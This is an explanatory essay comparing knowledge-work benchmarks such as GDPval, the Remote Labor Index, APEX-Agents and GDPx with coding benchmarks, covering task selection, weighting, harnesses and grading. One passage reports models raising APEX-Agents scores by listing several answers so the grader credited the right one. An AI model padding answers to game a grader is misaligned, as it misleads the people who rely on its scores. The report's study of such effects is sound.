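# Benchmarks for economically valuable knowledge work, and how they compare with coding benchmarks as measures of AI progress

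## What knowledge-work and coding benchmarks are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets researchers compare systems on the same work. Coding benchmarks consist of software tasks, and their scores usually come from running tests on the code a system writes. A prominent example is SWE-bench, in which systems repair real software. Knowledge-work benchmarks consist of professional tasks outside pure programming, such as preparing a budget, a legal memo or a sales presentation. A person or another AI model has to judge the finished product, usually called the deliverable. A prominent example is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025.

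### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops, and it keeps no memory from one call to the next. To produce a spreadsheet, it needs other software around it, called a harness. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model might reply with a request to open a file, in which case the harness opens the file and sends back the contents. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or hits a limit on time, steps or money. A model that works this way, over many steps and with tools such as a browser or a command line, is called an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Some writers use "scaffold" to mean the whole harness, while others use it only for the instructions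 and tool descriptions inside it.

A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and its harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used different harnesses for different models in their first results. They gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter, but ran Anthropic's Claude through its user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature. They also raised the win rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 5 percentage points without changing the model, mainly by prompting it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting its work.

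How much the harness matters in general is disputed, but it recently made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort in a minimal harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 98.6% at the same effort in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, publishes both scores. The minimal harness tests all models under the same conditions, while the richer one measures what a model can do with the features its maker built for it.

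Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when comparing leading models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it ran in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

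Comparisons like these seldom include a repeat run of the same setup as a control. Liu and Han (2026) included one in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which tested seven models in three coding harnesses. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness flipped the outcome of about 13% of tasks, roughly as many as rerunning the same setup did. On a larger set of tasks, eight of twelve gaps between harnesses stayed within 5 points. The larger gaps depended on which model the harness was paired with. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. In broader surveys, too, the model usually matters more than the harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the choice of harness shifted average scores by less than one point in either direction, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools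 many agent benchmarks, puts the range of model effects at 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies include different models. A sample that ranges from weak to strong models will almost inevitably show large gaps between them. The gaps among the few top models are only a few points, which is about as much as scores vary because of the harness or by chance between runs. A 2-point lead between models in different harnesses is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, while a 20-point lead is decent evidence unless the harness lacks something the model relies on, as may have happened on ARC-AGI-3.

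### A stage plot and a bug fix

In one GDPval task, an audio and video technician for a touring band of five musicians must send each venue a stage plot, the diagram that shows the local crew how to set up before the show. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that reruns GDPval on current models, publishes the full brief in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The two lead singers wear in-ear monitors but also want their voices in the wedges, the floor loudspeakers in front of them, so each vocal microphone's signal has to go to both the singer's ears and the main mixing desk. The drummer also sings, and wants a wedge at about the ten o'clock position instead of an in-ear monitor. The bass player wants a microphone for banter and also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box on stage. The technician must produce a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the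 stage at the bottom, icons for all the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top.

Parts of this task have right and wrong answers. The PDF must be one page long. "Stage right" means the performers' right, which is on the left of the page in this layout, so a plot with the bass player on the right of the page is a mirror image of the real stage. Other parts are open to interpretation. The guitar must be in the guitarist's wedge, but the plot may omit additional instrument microphones, so a competent technician could reasonably list a guitar input or leave it out. Judging whether a stagehand who has never met the band can read the icons at a glance takes taste and experience. For tasks like this, GDPval relies on people from the same occupation, who compare unlabeled deliverables from the AI and a professional and decide which is better. They consider structure,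 style and appearance as well as correctness.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a SWE-bench task that involves fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the report and the library's entire code, but not the tests used for grading, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. One test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, while others check that features that worked before still work. The fix counts only if every test passes.

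Hidden tests can expose mistakes that a reader might easily miss. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model's attempt to repair Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model edited the right function but wrote it as though a certain user setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the attempt scored zero. Nobody had to read the code to score it, and anyone can easily repeat the check.

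The same procedure does not measure qualities that no test covers. Jimenez and colleagues warn that code from language models is often less thorough, efficient or readable than a programmer's, and such code can still pass the tests. A test can also be too narrow. OpenAI found a task whose hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that was not in the bug report, so a sensible fix would fail.

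Expert comparison handles the stage plot better because an expert can recognise a good plot that looks nothing like the reference. It is also slow and expensive, and its result depends on the quality of the human work, so "better than this technician's plot" means more if the technician's plot was excellent. Neither method measures how the work holds up in use, such as when a crew sets up a stage from the AI's plot or a maintainer lives with its patch for a year. Both tasks also begin after somebody has worked out what needs doing. A real technician might have spent an afternoon on the phone finding out that the drummer wants both vocalists in the wedge, but the GDPval brief includes that fact. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they left out work that depends on communication between people or on proprietary software.

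### From exam questions to GDPval

Researchers' choice of what to test has depended heavily on what they knew how to grade. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from practice exams. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and is injured by an explosive charge in the driveway, and the model must decide whether he can recover damages. The researchers used multiple choice because free-form writing was hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. The largest GPT-3 model got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

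An MMLU score measures whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about legal damages, for example, but gives no direct evidence on whether it could draft a claim for them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tested models on actual work, which was fixing reported bugs in software. Programming was a natural place to start because the problems are hard but the answers are easy to check by running tests. Jimenez and colleagues assembled 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. On average, the bug report had 195 words, the project had 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' own fix changed about 33 of those lines. The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Leading models later passed 80% on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that version because they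 increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI researchers, added a monetary measure to coding benchmarks. Its tasks were freelance programming projects with real payouts, and the paper's title is a question about whether AI models could earn $1 million from them. The payouts tied scores to market prices, but only for software work.

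GDPval followed on 25 September 2025 and extended the approach to 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors. OpenAI selected them mainly by total wages and by how much of the work is done on a computer. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, called the gold subset. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) presents the sequence from MMLU through SWE-bench and SWE-Lancer to GDPval as a progression towards realism. This account is slightly generous to OpenAI, since university researchers led the work on both MMLU and SWE-bench, but what models have to produce did change over the sequence.

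In the first GDPval results, experts rated the deliverables of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure is now out of date. Artificial Analysis ranks newer models against one another, running them all in the same harness. In late November 2026, its top three were Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their ratings were within 10 points of one another, and each had a margin of error of about 26 points.

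### Why OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI measures capability directly because the usual measures of AI's economic impact are lagging indicators. Patwardhan and colleagues observe that attempts to measure this impact have mostly relied on adoption rates, usage patterns and the GDP growth that economists attribute to AI. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. A model could therefore already be able to do much of the work while adoption is still low, and a direct test should show this before the economic statistics do.

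The history supports part of this argument, that weak adoption is poor evidence of weak capability, but it doesn't show that a high score predicts adoption. Obstacles like those that slowed electricity may delay adoption in some occupations far longer than in others, and a test in which a model receives a complete brief and returns a file doesn't measure them. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. OpenAI also sells some of the models it tested, but this conflict of interest is less worrying because a competitor's model ranked first in its initial results.

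How much anyone can conclude about the economy from these scores depends on four things: what the benchmarks measure, given how people write and grade the tasks; how the choice of tasks affects the results; how AI companies use the scores when they release a model; and whether the scores predict which firms adopt AI and for what work.

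## Choosing which work to test

Nobody has a complete list of the world's office work to sample from at random, so benchmark builders need a rule for choosing tasks. That rule can greatly change the result. GDPval's best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. A month later, in October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reported that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the benchmark's projects to the standard of a paid freelancer. Both benchmarks used paid work that people do on a computer, and some of the same models were tested on both.

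### Starting from GDP

To choose GDPval's occupations, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These range from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together make up about three quarters of the economy. They then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. Some of the placements look odd, such as private detectives in retail trade and customer service representatives in finance and insurance.

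The researchers next identified occupations that people mostly do on a computer. They used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not. They kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with each task weighted based on the average of its O\*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance to the job.

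Suppose an occupation has three tasks with average ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2.0. If only the first is digital, the digital share is 0.9/2.0, or 45%, and the occupation does not qualify. If the second is also digital, the share is 1.5/2.0, or 75%, and the occupation qualifies. Registered nurses passed this test, but GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer.

Among the occupations that passed, the researchers picked the five in each sector with the highest total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay). The final list has 44 occupations instead of 45 because it includes only four from retail trade.

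GDPval screened occupations for digital work before ranking them by wages, so a sector with little well-paid computer work still contributes five occupations. The fifth in real estate is concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year. Real estate has as many tasks in GDPval as professional services, although its five occupations earn about $62 billion in total, compared with about $741 billion for the five in professional services, which include software developers, lawyers and accountants.

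Finally, OpenAI recruited people from each occupation to write tasks based on their own work. Applicants needed at least four years' experience, and fewer than 10% were accepted. Those who were had 14 years' experience on average. The writers matched their tasks to O\*NET's categories, which gives a rough measure of coverage. The published gold subset involves 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that the researchers counted, or about 14%. GDPval therefore covers many occupations but only a small part of the work in each. It also leaves out work that requires a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down.

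### Starting from projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They collected jobs that freelancers had already finished, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, rather than starting with the whole economy and narrowing down to tasks. Scale AI says freelance work gave it the clearest view of what AI agents can do on their own, because each project is complete and self-contained.

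Mazeika and colleagues considered O\*NET but used Upwork's 64 categories instead. Even O\*NET's most detailed list of activities includes items as generic as "Read materials to determine needed actions", so a benchmark could cover many such items without covering many kinds of freelance project.

They first removed the categories they could not test fairly. Some needed physical labour, such as local photography, while others needed a team or regular contact with the client, as in tutoring. Others, such as search engine optimisation, take months to show results. Deliverables also had to be viewable in a web browser, which ruled out desktop applications. Privacy concerns ruled out most legal work.

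That left 43 categories. The researchers posted a job advertisement in each and hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 apiece. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 previous jobs on the site. From 550 projects, the researchers discarded those with missing materials, unsuitable file formats or other problems. They ended up with 240, including a few dozen they had commissioned or found elsewhere online.

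In one project, a client wants five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds whose stems can be swapped out for a fresh battery. In another, the freelancer must redesign a bathroom and propose six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

The main advantage of this method is that somebody wanted most of these projects enough to pay for them. Mazeika and colleagues also compared their projects with 275 Upwork jobs from a random sample of 60 freelancers and found that the average length was about the same. Their evidence that RLI has a realistic mix of work is weaker. They compared the mix with the names of Upwork's categories, without counting the jobs in each category, and they acknowledge that actual jobs are more skewed towards software. *What do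 “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by the research group Epoch AI, attributes RLI's tilt towards multimedia work to the requirement that evaluators be able to judge the output by looking at it.

RLI left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. Of all the exclusions, this one matters most for interpreting the automation rate, RLI's headline score. It makes sense in a test meant to detect progress, but it means that the rate underestimates the share of all freelance work that AI can do. If writing made up a tenth of the market, and AI could complete 60% of it but only 2.5% of everything else, the overall rate would be about 8%, more than three times the published figure. Excluding whole categories is still better than removing each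 project that a model had solved, which would have pushed the score towards zero regardless of how capable the models were.

An employer can also choose tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the same standards as human colleagues. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria, which does not mean that they finished 65% of the jobs. The method gives Epoch a good idea of how much AI can help it, but a small research organisation's work is a poor guide to work at a hospital or a bank.

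### Starting from high pay, high returns or difficulty

Other builders select a few fields they consider especially valuable. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI models, built APEX-Agents to cover investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals in those fields wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours on average. In one, the model must decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. Brand and Burnham say the writers also revised tasks to make them harder for AI, partly using language models, and that it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work in these professions.

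GDPx is the newest of the group. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released it on 2 November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, chose eleven domains in which they expect the most capable models to be worth the most:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- cybersecurity and software engineering
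- alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* website lists 206 tasks from 14 data companies, each specialising in one of the benchmark's domains. The domains include software engineering, so GDPx is only partly a knowledge-work benchmark. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Most domains have only one supplier, so their results may depend a lot on one company's idea of what the work involves.

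The tasks were also chosen partly for their difficulty. Kan and colleagues discuss how much expertise it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that is hard for the right reasons and that models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. This suggests they were aiming for roughly that level of difficulty. If so, GDPx's low scores partly result from its design and do not mean that AI can do only a small part of the work in these fields.

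Agents' Last Exam sorts its tasks by difficulty into three tiers, called Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The Last-Exam tier represents the hardest professional work, and in June 2026 most of the tested combinations of model and harness scored 0% on it.

Selecting tasks for difficulty can affect scores even more than selecting a field. APEX-Agents and GDPx both cover law and finance. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on APEX-Agents. In November, when much stronger models were available, nearly every model scored zero on the law and finance tasks in GDPx, which were selected for difficulty. A difficult test is useful for comparing leading models, because they would all complete easy tasks. But tasks picked because AI fails at them don't represent a lawyer's usual work, so the pass rate reveals little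 about how much of that work AI can do.

### The top scores since autumn 2025

The table gives the top scores by date. Each benchmark has its own measure, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | What the score measures | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons that the model won or tied against a professional | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025); 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro (February 2026) |
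| RLI | Projects in which the AI's work was at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025); 4.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026); 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July 2026); 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Performance against a list of criteria | 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks passed | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 (June 2026) |
| GDPx | Overall score across eleven domains | 12.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 (early November 2026) |

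Brand and Burnham's February figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents predate several generations of models, and today's models can probably do considerably more. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis's newer ratings cannot extend this series, because they rank models only against one another.

RLI has the longest record on a single measure. Manus, a commercial AI agent, set the original 2.5% by completing six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, so Manus led by a single project. Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, shows little progress over the following months, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 3.75% and Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 4.17%.

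The scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Four months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 41.3%, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), a technology analyst's commentary that draws on Anthropic's published comparison. The same comparison gave about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

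Better models do not account for all of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% up to July, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents a stronger harness, more time and larger budgets for that round. It did not publish scores for older models under the new conditions, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much of the increase came from the models. The November scores are probably easier to compare with one another than with July's, since Anthropic published them together.

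Agents' Last Exam gives a rough idea of how much the harness can affect a model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, 23.0% and 21.1% in three different harnesses. Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0% in a fourth, so whether it ranks above or below GPT-5.5 depends on which GPT-5.5 score one uses.

### Why GDPval and RLI differed so much

Both benchmarks tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% in autumn 2025 did not come from testing different models. Patwardhan and colleagues report a 39.0% win rate for GPT-5 on GDPval, while Mazeika and colleagues found that it completed 1.7% of RLI projects. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Grok 4 completed more than 2.1% of RLI projects.

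The most convincing explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and typically end in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. RLI consists largely of video, 3D models, architecture, graphic design and audio. The results within RLI support this explanation, because success varied with the kind of work even though every project had the same rules for passing. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Outside those areas, the agents made elementary mistakes and had trouble checking what a 3D model looked like, though they could often write a decent report. Some delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

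RLI excluded most writing, the work that models did best, while GDPval includes plenty of it. This widened the gap between their scores. Merging the two sets of tasks would have produced a score in between, depending on how many tasks came from each.

Project length alone is probably not a big part of the explanation, even though the average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task. The evidence is mixed. On GDPval, models won less often as tasks got longer, but on RLI, the Center for AI Safety found in July 2026 that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. For example, the models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

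The standard for passing also differed, though it is hard to say which benchmark was stricter. GDPval's judges only compare two deliverables, whereas an RLI evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, using the freelancer's version as a reference, and can fail the project as soon as they find a fatal flaw. That is demanding when a project requires many files, and about 36% of the AI deliverables in the first round were incomplete. But work can lose on GDPval even if a client might have accepted and paid for it. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good. Neither team graded the same deliverables by both methods, so the effect of the standard is unknown.

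The two benchmarks also used different harnesses, and these results cannot show how much that affected the scores. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first RLI harness held models back, but they also report that its builders had substantially improved it by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed less than 4% of projects. A weak harness was therefore probably not the main reason for the near-zero scores of 2025, though it may have lowered them by a few points. Measuring each effect properly would require running one model in one harness on both sets of tasks and grading everything by one standard.

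### How weights change the ranking

A benchmark's headline score depends on how much each kind of work counts. Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of task, documents and design. Model A scores 80% on documents and 10% on design, while model B scores 60% and 40%. The share of tasks the builder gives to each kind determines which model gets the higher overall score.

| Share of tasks | Model A | Model B |
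|---|---|---|
| 80% documents, 20% design | 66% | 56% |
| 60% documents, 40% design | 52% | 52% |
| 30% documents, 70% design | 31% | 46% |

Model A leads by 10 points in the first case and trails by 15 in the last, though neither model has changed. An office that mostly writes reports should choose model A, and a design studio should choose model B, regardless of which leads the published ranking.

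OpenAI used GDP to choose which sectors GDPval includes, but the score weights every occupation equally. The gold subset has five tasks for each of the 44 occupations, and the full set has 30 for each. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year, about 16% of the roughly $3 trillion that all 44 occupations earn, but they account for 2.3% of the score. Concierges account for the same share of the score, though they earn well under 0.1% of the wages. A 74% result therefore doesn't mean that AI matches professionals on work worth 74% of these wages, let alone 74% of GDP.

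RLI shows how weighting projects by price can change a benchmark's results. Its automation rate counts every project equally, whether the client paid $50 or $20,000, but Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the projects each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the possible total ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but GPT-5 earned more ($1,180 against $858). Those two models completed only four or five projects each, so one additional expensive project could have reversed their order again, and the example is weaker evidence of which model is better than of how much weighting matters.

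### The dispute over GDP share

SemiAnalysis built GDPx in part as a rejection of GDPval's approach. Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to base a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O\*NET's list of occupations. Their argument has three premises:

1. The first trillion dollars of AI revenue will be concentrated in sectors where the most capable models bring a high return on investment, and will not be spread across the whole economy.
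2. The goal of the benchmark is to track the progress of the most capable models.
3. A benchmark with that goal should focus on the domains where those models will have the most impact.

The prediction about revenue is plausible. A trading firm or a chip designer can earn a great deal from a slightly better answer, so it has good reason to pay for the best model, unlike a property manager who needs a polite letter to a tenant. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI takes over. If competition pushes the price of a routine letter to a fraction of a cent, AI could write most of the country's letters and bring in very little revenue. The list of domains also doesn't follow from revenue alone. It includes alignment, for example, which is mostly research that AI developers do on their own systems, not a service they sell.

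SemiAnalysis and OpenAI differ most in their goals. OpenAI built GDPval to anticipate economic effects, which requires breadth. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that data on current AI use reveal little about areas where adoption is only beginning, whereas top-down selection covers those areas too. Choosing sectors by expected AI revenue would have a similar problem, since it assumes where AI will matter. A government that wants to know how AI might affect medical secretaries, social workers or registered nurses can learn something from GDPval. GDPx has no domain for any of these occupations, although US nurses alone earn a combined $323 billion a year.

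Someone could share SemiAnalysis's goal without agreeing that impact should determine which domains to test. To track the best models, a benchmark needs tasks that they often fail, and experts could write such tasks in almost any field. A disputed insurance claim with contradictory medical reports might distinguish between two leading models as well as a chip design task does. The insurance task would be less useful to a chip company deciding which model to buy, so SemiAnalysis's choice of domains is clearly better for that customer.

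In SemiAnalysis, Kan and colleagues raise a stronger objection to GDPval, arguing that its design predates the widespread use of agents and makes it inadequate for testing today's best models. Brand and Burnham had already judged in February 2026 that GDPval was closer than RLI or APEX-Agents to saturation, the point where top scores no longer separate models. This is a good reason to write harder tasks, but OpenAI could write them for the same 44 occupations without dropping nurses and social workers.

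Breadth alone does not make GDPval a good estimate for the whole labour market. Such an estimate would require scoring each occupation separately and weighting the scores by wages or employment. In the gold subset, a single task can move an occupation's score by 20 points. The full set would give steadier scores, but most of it is not public.

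## Writing the tasks and running the models

After choosing the work, benchmark builders must decide how much information and time to give the model, which tools to provide, and whether to publish the tasks. Any of these decisions can change the same model's score.

### How much the prompt tells the model

A GDPval prompt gives the full context of the task, and the model gets one chance to respond, without asking questions or showing anyone a draft. To see how GPT-5 would perform with less guidance, Patwardhan and colleagues gave it prompts that were on average 42% as long as the originals. These left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work lower on the shorter prompts, and it struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

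This is good evidence that detailed briefs raised GPT-5's score. The experiment tested only that one model, from 2025, so it doesn't show how much detailed briefs help today's models. It also used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates can't be compared with the published ones. Some of the loss may reflect the graders' taste, because a model that isn't told which format the client wants may choose a sensible one that the grader likes less.

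Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and RLI supply only the information a task requires. They consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business, but much tidier than an office, where an employee works with several applications, files and tasks at once. GDPval tasks are also short for an AI agent, averaging 31 turns (rounds of the model acting and seeing the result) and 17 minutes, according to *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026). That paper's own simulated projects, in which the agent can search about 112 files on an imaginary worker's computer, averaged 2,272 turns and more than eight hours.

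### Messy files and unstated problems

Newer benchmarks put some of the instructions in the files. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced 91 tasks set in four fictional projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for a heavy-industry company. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months writing the tasks. The model works from nearly 2,000 files, which include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict one another, and the model still can't ask anyone a question. Each task is a separate run, and in later weeks the model may receive a standard version of the earlier work instead of its own. This prevents poor work in one week from affecting the next, but it also means the benchmark doesn't measure how a model's early mistakes would affect its later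 work.

For each grading criterion, Artificial Analysis worked out the minimum set of files a model had to read. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the prompt, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. The difficulty of finding and combining information probably explains much of this gap, although criteria that draw on many files may be harder in other ways. Claude Fable 5 led when the benchmark came out in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

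As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first (1811), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (1796) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1781), with margins of error of about 10 points either way. The ratings combine correctness, analysis and presentation. Like the firm's GDPval ratings, they only rank models against one another.

In some tasks, the client doesn't know that there is a problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes DAYJOB: Tax, a benchmark of tax work that the company released on 27 October. Each of its 50 environments consists of a client's request and a set of records, with 1,789 files in all and a median of 30 per environment. In one, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before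 the sale. Both dates qualify, but she could lose the tax break if the sale slips past August 2027, so a good adviser would warn her about that deadline. OpenAI's Astra didn't mention it in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

In another assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, where it may owe taxes.

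Surge AI reports that the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%. If every model made five attempts at each task, as in Anna's case, those rates amount to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, too close to show which model is better. The low rates also don't prove that the models fail because they miss unstated problems. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so on a task with 20 criteria, a tax return with two errors fails even if the model spotted everything the client had missed.

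A task that leaves out details can also have no single right answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. In July 2026, they discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to one question. The grading checked only whether the right answer was there, so models lost no points for including wrong ones. Some of this hedging was reasonable, because the task hadn't specified what the client wanted.

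Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times and kept 80 in each of the three fields. They put the missing preferences into emails, spreadsheets and other documents, told the models that context might be there, and gave hedged answers no credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, though they did considerably better in those runs. The new score therefore depends partly on whether a model searches the messages, which seems fair to test in a benchmark of office work.

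Scores rose overall once the tasks were clearer. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the lead with 75.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on the original version in February. Both the tasks and the models have changed, so the difference doesn't measure model progress alone.

### What the harness adds

GPT-5 lost many GDPval comparisons because its files looked bad. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. Their general prompt told the model to avoid unusual characters, inspect its files as images for cut-off or overlapping text, fix any problems and check again.

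The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by the 5 percentage points mentioned earlier. The researchers credit the prompt for that gain, but they also had GPT-5 produce four versions of each deliverable and pick the best, which may account for some of it. Inspecting a slide also doesn't guarantee that a model can fix it, since most of the files still had egregious errors.

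Some newer models check their work without a reminder. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its files an average of 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. The two Claude models also had the highest ratings for presentation. The agent prompt in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes no instruction to inspect the finished pages. A prompt like OpenAI's would probably be more useful to a model that never looks at its pages than to one that already does.

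RLI's harness changed far more. In the first round, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound.

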